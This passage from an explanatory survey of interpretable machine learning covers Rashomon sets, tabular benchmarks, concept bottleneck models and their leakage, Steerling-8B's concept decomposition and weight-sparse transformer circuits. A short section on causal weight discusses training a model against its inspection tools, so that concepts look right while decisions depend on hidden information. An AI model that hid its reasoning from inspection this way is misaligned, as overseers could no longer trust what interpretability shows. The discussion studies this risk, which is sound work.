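where ε is the largest difference in error that one is willing to ignore. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Rudin argues that when this set is large, it often contains a readable model. Vidal and Ferry cite a 2022 paper by Semenova and colleagues for the conclusion that people can then choose a model for its simplicity without giving up performance.

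Noise is one reason the Rashomon set can be large. Suppose the best model separates good and bad credit risks with a complicated curve on a chart of income against debt. If applicants near the curve are almost equally likely to repay or default, moving the boundary a little hardly changes the error, so many different boundaries are about equally good. If a decision tree's stepped boundary stays close enough to the curve, the tree is in the Rashomon set too.

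If the outcomes change sharply at the boundary, a staircase approximation has much less room for error. Having many good models also doesn't guarantee that one of them is simple, because they might all be complicated.

Exact search can test the argument on a particular dataset. If the best list of three rules has a much higher error than a random forest, no list of three rules is in the Rashomon set. On the reoffending data, short lists and random forests were about equally accurate, so the argument holds there.

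Models in the set can still disagree about individuals. When Angelino and colleagues limited CORELS to age and prior convictions, it found an even shorter list, which predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior convictions and for anyone under 25 with two or three. This list was again about as accurate as COMPAS. But only the longer list above predicts a new charge for a 19-year-old man with no convictions, and only the shorter one predicts a new charge for a 24-year-old with two. Both lists are easy to read, but a court couldn't tell from reading them which one to use. The algorithm of Babbar and colleagues can also compute sets of near-optimal trees, which would let a court check how many of the trees agree about a defendant.

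### Tests on larger benchmarks

Additive models look weaker in more recent benchmarks. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 models, including the EBM, on 51 datasets they selected by hand from 1,053. They tuned most of the models with 200 random settings and also tested weighted combinations of the tuned versions.

TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. A model's rating depends on how often it beats each of the others on a dataset. A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated model should win ten times for every loss. The default random forest is rated 1,000. These ratings come from a mid-2026 copy of the leaderboard in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*. The last column follows from the definition of Elo.

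| Model | Elo | Expected share of wins against the EBM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | about 1,430 | 72% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,375 | 64% |
| LimiX (foundation model, default settings) | 1,361 | 63% |
| EBM | 1,272 | |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 17% |

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) still describes the EBM's accuracy as comparable to that of XGBoost and random forests. This is fair for random forests, which rank below the EBM even after tuning. But XGBoost is clearly ahead of the EBM, and another dozen leaderboard entries rank above XGBoost.

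Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so beating an AUC of 0.850 with 0.851 counts the same as beating 0.700. The ratings show that boosted trees usually predict better than EBMs, but not whether the difference would matter to a bank. The EBM's rating is also for a weighted combination of many EBMs, and the single EBM that a person would read may score somewhat lower. If the combination averages the EBMs' probabilities instead of their log-odds, it is no longer exactly an additive model.

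Tabular foundation models have since raised the standard. Developers train these networks on many tables in advance, and a user then supplies a new table's training rows as part of the input. In TabArena, the foundation model TabPFNv2 was well ahead of the other models on the 33 datasets small enough for it. The industry analyst AIMultiple reports similar results from its 2026 benchmark. On tables of up to 1,000 rows with only numeric columns, the foundation model LimiX-2 had an average AUC of 0.937. Logistic regression was close behind at 0.912, but it scored only 0.775 on small tables that also had categories, such as occupation. On mixed tables of 1,001 to 10,000 rows, LimiX-2 averaged 0.855 and the best older method, the boosted-tree program CatBoost, averaged 0.834.

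A better model also shrinks the Rashomon set, because the set depends on the lowest achievable error. On a table with these average scores, a bank willing to give up 0.01 of AUC for readability would have accepted any model above 0.824 when CatBoost was the best available. With LimiX-2, the threshold rises to 0.845, which excludes even CatBoost. An additive model that was almost as accurate as the best model in 2019 may therefore be noticeably less accurate than the best in 2026, even though its own accuracy hasn't changed.

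These benchmarks provide even less support for very small models. TabArena does not include optimal trees or rule lists, and Vidal and Ferry write that single trees, even optimal ones, are "rarely competitive for complex prediction tasks". The evidence for simple models is strongest for noisy tables with a modest number of meaningful columns, such as criminal or medical records. A bank can train an EBM and a foundation model on its own records and compare them on applicants held out from training, instead of relying on averages over other people's datasets.

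### Images and text

There is no comparable evidence for the claim on images or language. A column such as "prior convictions" means the same thing in every row, but the pixel in the tenth row and tenth column may show an eye in one photograph and the sky in another. A curve for that pixel would be easy to plot, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about what the picture shows. Image labels are also often much less noisy than records of reoffending, so fewer errors are unavoidable. On handwritten digits, even Frosst and Hinton's large soft decision tree made about four times as many errors as a neural network.

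Ji and colleagues note that many self-explaining image models use a network to extract features from an image and then add up the features' contributions. The final sum is readable, but the features come from the unreadable part of the model.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks instead stack several layers of curves, so that sums of curves become the inputs to further curves. One can still plot each curve. But Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that these networks are slow and unstable to train, and perform worse than standard networks as the model or the number of inputs grows. They also write that linear and additive models were not powerful enough for complex language tasks. A word's meaning often depends on many surrounding words at once, which a sum of terms for single words or pairs can't represent. Readable designs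 for images and text therefore have to keep most of a neural network and make only part of its computation readable, or restrict how its units connect.

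## Networks that predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck splits an image network into two parts. The first estimates named quantities, such as the size of any bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and the second works out the answer from those estimates alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and showed how to convert almost any network by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept, then training each unit to match people's labels for that concept.

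### Training on concepts and answers

If x is the input, g the first part and f the second, the model computes

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

where ĉ is the list of estimated concepts and ŷ is the answer. The training data must include the correct answer y and the correct value c of every concept, so somebody has to label the concepts. After training, the model needs only x.

There are two losses. The concept loss L_C measures how far the estimates ĉ are from the labels c, and the task loss L_Y measures how far the answer ŷ is from y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

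- **Independent training** fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concepts, separately. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- **Sequential training** fits g first and then fits f to g's estimates, so f can adapt to g's usual mistakes.
- **Joint training** fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C. A small λ lets the concept estimates drift from their labels if that improves the answers.

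They tested the models on two tasks. One used 36,369 knee X-rays, to be graded from 0 to 3 for arthritis, with ten concepts that radiologists use to assign the grade. The other used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The standard network in the last row had the same design but no concept labels.

| Training | X-ray grade (root mean squared error) | Birds given the wrong species |
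| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not worsen predictions, and the sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. The sequential and independent models got 3.4 percent of the attributes wrong, or about four per photograph.

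Training on the concepts from the start also worked better than looking for them afterwards. When Koh and colleagues used linear formulas to predict the same bird attributes from the standard network's internal values, the error was 9.3 percent.

Concepts can also make a model less dependent on irrelevant cues. In another experiment, each bird species appeared against one kind of background during training, such as a forest path, and a different kind during testing. The standard network misclassified 63 percent of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50 percent. Many species share attributes such as black wings, so these attributes appeared against many backgrounds and were hard to predict from the background alone. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit might not hold for other concepts or other changes to the images.

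### Correcting a concept

Because f receives only the concept estimates, a person can change one and see how this affects f's output. If a radiologist recognises that a supposed bone spur is a fault in the image, she can set the bone spur estimate to zero, and f recalculates the grade.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's estimates with the labels in the dataset. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups to get a large improvement. Independent training gave the most accurate grades once they had corrected all ten X-ray concepts, because f had learned from true concepts. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the other methods.

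Corrections can also help one model less than another that is about as accurate. For the X-rays, f was a small three-layer network. Replacing it with a single linear layer, which is easier to read, hardly changed the accuracy before correction but made the corrections less useful. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

Correcting a concept's value shows how the model's prediction would change, but it doesn't show what would happen to the patient if the symptom itself changed. For example, swelling might be a good sign of arthritis without causing it. The model could then rely heavily on swelling, even though reducing the swelling would do nothing for the disease.

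### Leakage

Concept scores can carry unlabelled information, like the postcode hidden in the decimals of the loan network's "stable employment" score. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose two birds both have red wings, but the model scores "red wing" at 0.91 for one and 0.96 for the other. If that difference reflects a feature that is not on the concept list, such as tail shape, f could use it to tell the birds apart.

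Joint training can reward a network for hiding a signal about the species in a concept score. With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering the score from 0.96 to 0.91 when the concept is present adds 0.053 to the concept loss, or about 0.0005 after weighting by a λ of 0.01. If the hidden signal raises the probability of the correct species from 0.6 to 0.7, the task loss falls by 0.154, nearly 300 times as much. Koh and colleagues used this value of λ for the bird dataset. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which uses the same two datasets, acknowledges that its results depend heavily on λ.

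Correcting the estimates can reveal the problem. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 on the X-rays, replacing the model's estimates with the true concepts made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. The second part had evidently learned to use information in the estimates other than what their names describe.

Independent training largely prevents this leakage, because f is trained on the true labels and so never learns to use the extra digits. On the birds, though, the independently trained model's error rate was 4 points higher than the jointly trained model's. Some of the joint model's advantage may therefore come from leakage.

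### Side channels

An incomplete list of concepts encourages leakage. The network can instead pass the missing information to the output openly, by computing a set of unnamed values z from the input and giving the answer f(ĉ, z). Gao and colleagues call models with such a side channel "hybrid bottlenecks" and trace them to work from 2021 and 2022.

Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that changing a concept's value may barely affect the prediction if z also contains evidence of that concept from the image. A radiologist who sets "bone spurs" to zero might then see the grade hardly move and wrongly conclude that the model gives bone spurs little weight.

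One remedy is to remove the named concepts from the side channel, z. Gao and colleagues describe a language model, CB-LLM, that does this with adversarial training. A second network is trained to recover the concepts from z, while the main network is trained to prevent this. Another approach, the concept embedding model, has no separate channel but represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. This makes the model more flexible but leaves even more room for unlabelled information.

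### A library of 33,000 concepts

A language model needs many more concepts than the ten that are enough to grade a knee, because it writes about subjects as varied as cooking and tax law. Steerling-8B, a language model that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, has 8 billion parameters and a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it.

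Nobody could label a trillion words by hand, so they built a system called Atlas to do it in three stages:

1. They divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model tagged each passage with words for its subject, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. They sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning and discarded about 17,000 that did not hold together. A language model named the remaining groups, and they merged near-duplicates.
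3. They trained a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts to any passage, and ran it on 11 billion passages.

The library has 33,732 entries. Nearly all are subjects, from broad ones such as politics to narrow ones such as gradient descent. The rest cover tone, references to demographic groups, and topics relevant to AI safety.

The labels are imperfect. A language model rated their relevance to passages that the smaller model had not seen in training, and the average was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution about automatic labels. They asked two vision-language models which of two images was redder, and the answer sometimes changed when they swapped the images.

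### Splitting a score into concepts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in, beginning with the one it is most confident about, whereas most language models write one token after another. It learned to do this by restoring hidden tokens during training.

For each position, the transformer produces a list of numbers h. In an ordinary model, h goes straight to the output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Steerling-8B has a concept module in between, which rewrites h as a sum:

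h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the contribution of the named concepts, û is the contribution of about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model finds by itself, and ε is what is left over (the residual). Each named concept i has an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1, which depends on the text, and a fixed vector Kᵢ, and k̂ is the sum of all the kᵢKᵢ. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position.

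The output layer is linear, so the score for a token y is also a sum:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the output layer's vector for y. Suppose the model is filling the blank in "The senator voted to cut ___". The following numbers are invented to show how the score for "taxes" might break down.

| Part | Activation | Vector · W_y | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Government budgets" | 0.9 | 2.0 | +1.8 |
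| "Formal tone" | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| "Team sports" | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Unnamed concept 40,211 | 0.8 | 3.0 | +2.4 |
| Unnamed concept 71,905 | 0.6 | 1.5 | +0.9 |
| Residual | | | +0.6 |
| Total | | | 5.8 |

Deleting "government budgets" from the sum, with everything else fixed, would lower the score for "taxes" by exactly 1.8. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so "taxes" would become about six times less likely relative to a token whose score did not change.

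The products in the third column do not depend on the text, so the list of tokens that a named concept promotes is the same for every prompt. This is a model-level explanation of how the named concepts affect the output, although the full table has about 3.4 billion entries.

The sum would be exact even if the concepts were poor, because the residual makes up any difference, as the error terms do in Anthropic's attribution graphs. A better test is whether the concepts account for most of the prediction and whether their names are right.

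### Training the concepts to do the work

Madsen and colleagues add three losses to the usual one for predicting text.

The concept loss trains the named activations to match the Atlas labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model combines the activations k₁, k₂ and so on at the hidden positions into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃) …

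With activations of 0.5 and 0.2 at two positions and zero elsewhere, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. A reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce the part of h that the correctly labelled concepts don't account for, which leaves less for the residual. An independence loss discourages the unnamed concepts from repeating what the named ones represent. Training also randomly drops parts of the residual, so the model can't rely on it too much.

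To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's named activations with the true labels during training, as independent training does. They did this every time at first, then less often, down to half the time. They phased it out over a further 150 billion tokens of training because no labels are available when people use the model. During that stage, the loss for predicting text could again push the activations to carry unlabelled information, while the concept loss worked against this.

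They measure how much work the concepts do by the concept contribution, which is the share of the score, in absolute terms, that does not come from the residual:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) ÷ (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

Its average was 85 percent after the main training run, 88 percent after the additional 150 billion tokens and 89 percent after training on instructions. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) also reports that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But Madsen and colleagues decided to keep it because smaller models they trained entirely without a residual lost too much capability.

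This percentage counts named and unnamed concepts together. In the invented example, the concept contribution is (1.9 + 3.3) ÷ 5.8, or about 90 percent, but the named concepts supply only 33 percent. A high percentage therefore means that little of the score comes from the residual, but a reader may still be unable to understand most of the score. The percentage can also include contributions that don't affect the output, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

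### Checking the names

Since a language model named the concepts, the names might sound sensible without fitting the texts. To test this, Madsen and colleagues listed the words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, ranked by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) ÷ P(w)

where P(w | c) is the frequency of word w in passages with concept c and P(w) is its frequency overall.

Nine people first judged the word lists for 100 concepts without seeing the names. They found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of the lists and judged 27 percent to be borderline and 17 percent incoherent. Eight people then rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

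| Source of the name | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A different concept from a nearby subject | 2.08 |

The Atlas names were at least as good as the ones people wrote. But the study covered a tiny part of the library, and the word lists came from labelled texts rather than from Steerling-8B. The study therefore shows that the names suit the labels, but it doesn't show whether the model's internal concepts match those names.

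Guide Labs also reports that the model's activations detect named concepts in new text with an AUC of 0.962. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most, and the average rating for the final version was 3.81. No part of the main training required this match, so it is some evidence that the vectors acquired the intended meanings.

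The concept loss, 0.002, is much harder to interpret. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage in the test described above. If that is typical, giving each of the 33,732 concepts the same small probability in every passage would produce a loss of about 0.002.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

To measure how the concept module affects the loss a model reaches with a given amount of compute, Madsen and colleagues trained small ordinary language models and small diffusion models, each with and without the module. They trained each of these four kinds at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget, covering three orders of magnitude of compute in total. They then fitted a power law to the best loss at each budget as a function of compute.

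| Kind of model | Fall in loss per tenfold increase in compute, without module | With module |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 15.3% |

These percentages follow from the exponents in the paper. The loss fell faster with the module than without it, whereas it would have fallen more slowly if the module's penalty grew with scale. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount for each kind of model instead of imposing a growing penalty. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the same work, describes the penalty as a small constant gap.

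The steeper fall probably does not mean that readable models would eventually overtake ordinary ones. The library is the same size in every model, so the module makes up about 89 percent of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4 percent of Steerling-8B. This handicaps the smallest models most, which makes the improvement with size look faster. The experiments are good evidence that the gap does not grow over the tested range, but they don't determine how large it would be at much larger sizes.

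Madsen and colleagues also used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's loss. Their best fit gave 2.61, but the true value was 2.72, so on average the model gave the correct tokens roughly 10 percent less probability than predicted. Extending the straight line on a logarithmic chart would have given 2.25, so this kind of extrapolation needs care.

The measures of interpretability also improved with compute in the small models. Larger models detected concepts better, kept named and unnamed concepts more separate, and relied less on the residual. Models with more training data had concept vectors that matched their names better. But Steerling-8B's concept contribution was 88 percent before instruction training, below the 92 percent predicted from compute alone. Instruction training raised that contribution slightly but increased the overlap between named and unnamed concepts by 85 percent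 on the paper's measure.

### Comparison with ordinary language models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B only with models that had more training compute. The averages cover seven benchmarks before instruction training and six afterwards.

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average before instruction training | Average after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
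| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling-8B as within about 10 percent of the other models on average. This is accurate before instruction training, but the average includes two models that Steerling-8B beats, and it scores 8 to 16 points below the other four. After instruction training, it beats only LLaMA2 and scores about 20 points below the three strongest models.

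LLaDA is the most similar, since it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. It was trained with about twice the compute and scores 10 points higher before instruction training. But some of that gap may have nothing to do with concepts. Madsen and colleagues found that their training data had too little mathematics and code, and that late in the main run they had hidden too many tokens at once, which damaged the model's general knowledge. The further 150 billion tokens of training partly corrected these problems. Measuring how much the module itself lowers the score at this size would require training the same model without it on the same data.

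### The transformer before the concepts

The concept module comes after the entire transformer, so it explains only what happens after most of the computation is done. If the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a concept such as "European capitals" could raise the scores of Paris, Rome and Madrid by similar amounts. The earlier layers would have to identify Paris and pass this on through other concepts or the residual, and the module does not show how they identified it.

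Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability as a guarantee for particular questions about the model and do not claim that people can understand all of it. Guide Labs likewise calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model".

Madsen and colleagues trace an output back to the prompt by gradually changing each prompt token's vector from that of a blank to its actual value and adding up the effect on the output's score. The blank is a less artificial starting point in Steerling-8B than in ordinary language models, which have no trained blank. However, Steerling-8B's training didn't include the mixtures of blanks and real tokens that this method uses. The method shows which parts of the prompt mattered, but not how the layers combined them. The model can also retrieve similar passages from its training data, although Madsen and colleagues stress that similarity doesn't mean those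 passages caused the output.

### Do the concepts have causal weight?

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a different objection. Guide Labs trained the activations to match labels, and the post compares this to the "Most Forbidden Technique", a term for training a model against the tools people use to inspect it. Such training might produce activations that match their labels while the model's decisions depend on something else.

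The exact split addresses part of this objection, because every contribution enters the final score. But the named contributions could be small or unimportant. A more direct test is to push the model towards a concept and see whether the text changes. Madsen and colleagues added the vectors of 72 randomly chosen concepts to the model's hidden values, one at a time, and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. They compared this with describing the concept in the prompt.

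| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the vector, after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Adding the vector, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The vectors clearly influenced the text, though a prompt produced better writing. After the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly Madsen and colleagues pushed them. They attribute this to the model never having encountered such an intervention, so during further training they added short phases that rewarded the model for activating the concept in question and for producing words associated with it.

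This made steering more reliable but weakened it as evidence against the objection, because the model had learned to pass the test. An intervention also shows how the model responds when someone changes a concept, which may differ from how the model uses that concept otherwise.

Barbiero and colleagues tested Steerling-8B without steering it, checking whether small input changes that alter the model's final hidden values also alter its named activations. Their measure runs from 0, if the named concepts account for all of the change, to 1, if they account for none. It fell below 0.1 with the 500 most active concepts. The same kind of measure stayed above 0.8 for the written reasoning of another language model, Qwen2.5.

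This is encouraging, but they left the unnamed concepts out of the calculation, so we can't tell from the result how much of the full model's output depends on the named ones. Even 500 concepts are far too many for a person to follow. When Barbiero and colleagues kept only 16, the model's predictions got worse.

### Comparing designs at a small scale

Barbiero and colleagues also trained four small language models from scratch that differ mainly in what they add to the named concepts. All four use GPT-2's transformer design, a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens and 623 concepts extracted with the Atlas method, and all were trained on simple children's stories. One has no residual, one has an unrestricted residual, one copies Steerling's design, and one uses the group's own design, ICRM.

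ICRM follows two rules, isolation and consistency. Isolation means that the concept part learns to predict the text by itself, while the residual learns only to correct the concept part's predictions and does not affect its training. Switching the residual off therefore leaves the same concept part that training it alone would have produced. Consistency means that changing a concept should change the full model's scores by the same amount as it changes the concept part's scores. In the knee example, this would stop a side channel from cancelling the radiologist's correction.

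Perplexity measures how well the models predict text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. With named concepts alone, the perplexity was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a residual removed most of the gap, and ICRM had the lowest perplexity of the four.

An unrestricted residual also reduced the effect of changing a concept to about a third of what it was with no residual. In ICRM the effect was about twice as large as with the unrestricted residual, and it was the same whether the residual was on or off. The Steerling-like model had the weakest average effect, but the comparison is not quite fair because Barbiero and colleagues changed its concepts by adding vectors in early layers, whereas they changed the activations directly in the other models. In another test, adding vectors gave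 the Steerling-like model the sharpest control, and suppressing a group of concepts almost eliminated the associated words.

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that ICRM's design keeps the residual, which nobody can read, from interfering with the concepts. With the residual switched off, ICRM predicted text about as badly as the model that never had one, so most of its fluency came from the residual. A larger concept library might reduce the need for a residual, but 623 concepts were far too few even for children's stories.

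### Designs without a list of concepts

Gao and colleagues' survey includes several designs that don't need a list of concepts in advance. Backpack language models give each word several fixed vectors, roughly one per sense, and predict from a weighted sum of them. B-cos language models replace the usual linear operations with ones that favour close alignment between weights and inputs, so that a linear summary of each prediction follows the evidence more faithfully. Codebook features restrict the hidden values to combinations of a limited set of learned vectors, and people then have to work out what those vectors mean.

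## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

The concepts behind Steerling-8B's output are named, but its transformer layers are still hard to read. Another approach restricts how the units inside transformer layers connect, without naming any concepts in advance.

In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero. If the transformer keeps a list of 2,048 numbers, called channels, for each token, then every MLP unit reads all 2,048 channels and adds to all of them, so it has 4,096 connections. To work out what the unit does, a person would have to know what each channel represents, but thousands of other units also write to those channels. One hypothesis about why this is hard is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units. A dense network would then approximate a much larger network with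 few connections.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train that larger network directly. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. At that rate, an average unit in the example would have about four connections instead of 4,096.

### Keeping the weights sparse during training

The models resemble GPT-2 and learn to predict the next token of Python code that other language models wrote for this training. After each training step, the algorithm keeps a fixed fraction of the weights in each matrix, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. If the fraction is one half, a matrix containing 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6 becomes 0.8, 0, 0 and −0.6.

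A weight at zero can become nonzero again, because the algorithm still calculates an update for every weight. If the update makes a zero weight large enough, it replaces another weight, which is set to zero. Training starts with a dense model and steadily lowers the number of nonzero weights allowed over the first half of the run, which works much better than starting with a sparse model. Another rule protects the last few connections of each unit, because units that lose them tend to stop working. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at various points in each layer.

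One part of the model stays dense, a table that scores every possible next token based only on the current token. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries, but anyone can look up an entry and see what it means. Without the table, the sparse weights would have to store common pairs of tokens.

Removing weights from a model after training does not have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from a trained image transformer and examined the circuits for recognising different classes. These circuits had fewer weights only because the whole model did, and they made up at least as large a share of the model's remaining weights as before.

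### Isolating the circuit for one task

A sparse model can still have millions of nonzero weights, so Gao and colleagues look for the few that matter for a particular task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens, such as a colon or a comma depending on whether the code is inside a dictionary or a list.

They describe the network as nodes joined by connections. A node is a single MLP unit, a single number inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel. Each nonzero weight is a connection. Pruning then gives every node a switch and searches for the switch settings that minimise

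task loss + c × number of nodes switched on

where c is a constant. A node that is switched off keeps its average activation over the training text, whatever the input. An on-off switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. The search usually aims for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the correct token.

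### The circuit that closes a quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. In this vocabulary, a bracket and a quotation mark form one token, so the opening token is `("` or `('` and the closing token is `")` or `')`. Gao and colleagues found that one model chooses the closing token in five steps:

1. At the opening token, channel 207 carries the signal for a double mark and channel 205 the signal for a single one.
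2. In the first MLP, unit 863 reads channel 207 and responds to double marks, while unit 2790 reads channel 205 and responds to single marks.
3. Both units raise channel 985, which therefore detects an opening mark of either type. They move channel 460 in opposite directions, so that it is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
4. In layer 10, attention head 82 computes its key from channel 985 and its value, the number it will copy, from channel 460. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the last token attends mostly to the opening mark.
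5. The head copies the value from the opening mark into channel 83 at the last token, and the output layer uses channel 83 to choose the closing token.

Step 4 works because a head divides its attention among tokens in proportion to e raised to the product of query and key. With invented numbers, if the product is 6 for the opening mark and 0 for each of 20 other tokens, the opening mark gets 403 ÷ (403 + 20), or 95 percent, of the attention.

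The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections: two into the MLP units, four out of them, two into the attention head and one out of it. A person can follow it with pen and paper. Explaining a circuit like this took a researcher about a day of work, including removing by hand some unnecessary nodes that pruning had left in.

The two MLP units and the head's key–query and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation leaves out 32 of them. Gao and colleagues also found that only some of the nodes keep a single meaning across all the training text.

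### Tests by ablation and by prediction

Gao and colleagues test whether a circuit is sufficient by fixing every other node at its average and checking whether the circuit still performs the task. They test whether it is necessary by fixing the circuit's nodes instead and leaving the rest of the model running. Performance on the tasks collapsed in the second test.

The circuits are also much smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Pruning both models to any given loss on the tasks left the sparse one with about one-sixteenth as many connections.

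Predicting behaviour that nobody has looked for is a better test of an explanation. Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head classifies the list as nested if the average is above some threshold. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The model should therefore make mistakes on long nested lists, and an extra open bracket in a comment should make it close a simple list with two brackets.

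Gao and colleagues tried both, and the model failed as predicted. The long lists caused errors even in the unpruned model, and dense models of similar ability failed on them too. These failures are good evidence that the model takes an average. But the circuit is harder to isolate than the first one. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation leaves out nodes with another 1,217.

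### What sparsity costs

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better, since there are more possible places for the same number of connections.

The models in this comparison had between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues report that keeping the circuits readable becomes difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Larger models exist with a smaller share of their weights at zero. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained transformers with 416 million weights to predict steps in computer-checked proofs, with up to 90 percent of the weights at zero. At 90 percent,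 about 42 million weights are nonzero, a share one hundred times as large as in a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues cite a chip that performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else, so skipping scattered zeros saves much less time than one might expect. They think the method is unlikely ever to produce a model as capable as the best dense ones. Instead, they hope to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for mechanisms that larger models share.

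### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They train the sparse model alongside a series of bridges, one before each attention or MLP step. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's values into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. Training adds three requirements to the usual one of predicting text:

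- The encoders and decoders must predict each model's values accurately from the other's.
- If a calculation starts in the dense model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the sparse model, its output must match the dense model's.
- The same must hold for a calculation that starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

This is stricter than training two models to give the same answers, because their intermediate values must also be interchangeable. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP steps, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide the steps between the two models. But training uses only the mixtures that switch between models once.

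In one test, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to its value for a single mark, and used the bridge to make the equivalent change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they edited a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model responded less strongly.

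This evidence is preliminary because it comes from only two edits to small models. The edits show that the dense model uses information similar to the sparse model's, but the dense model could still compute it differently. The same uncertainty applies to the sparse substitutes for a dense model's layers.
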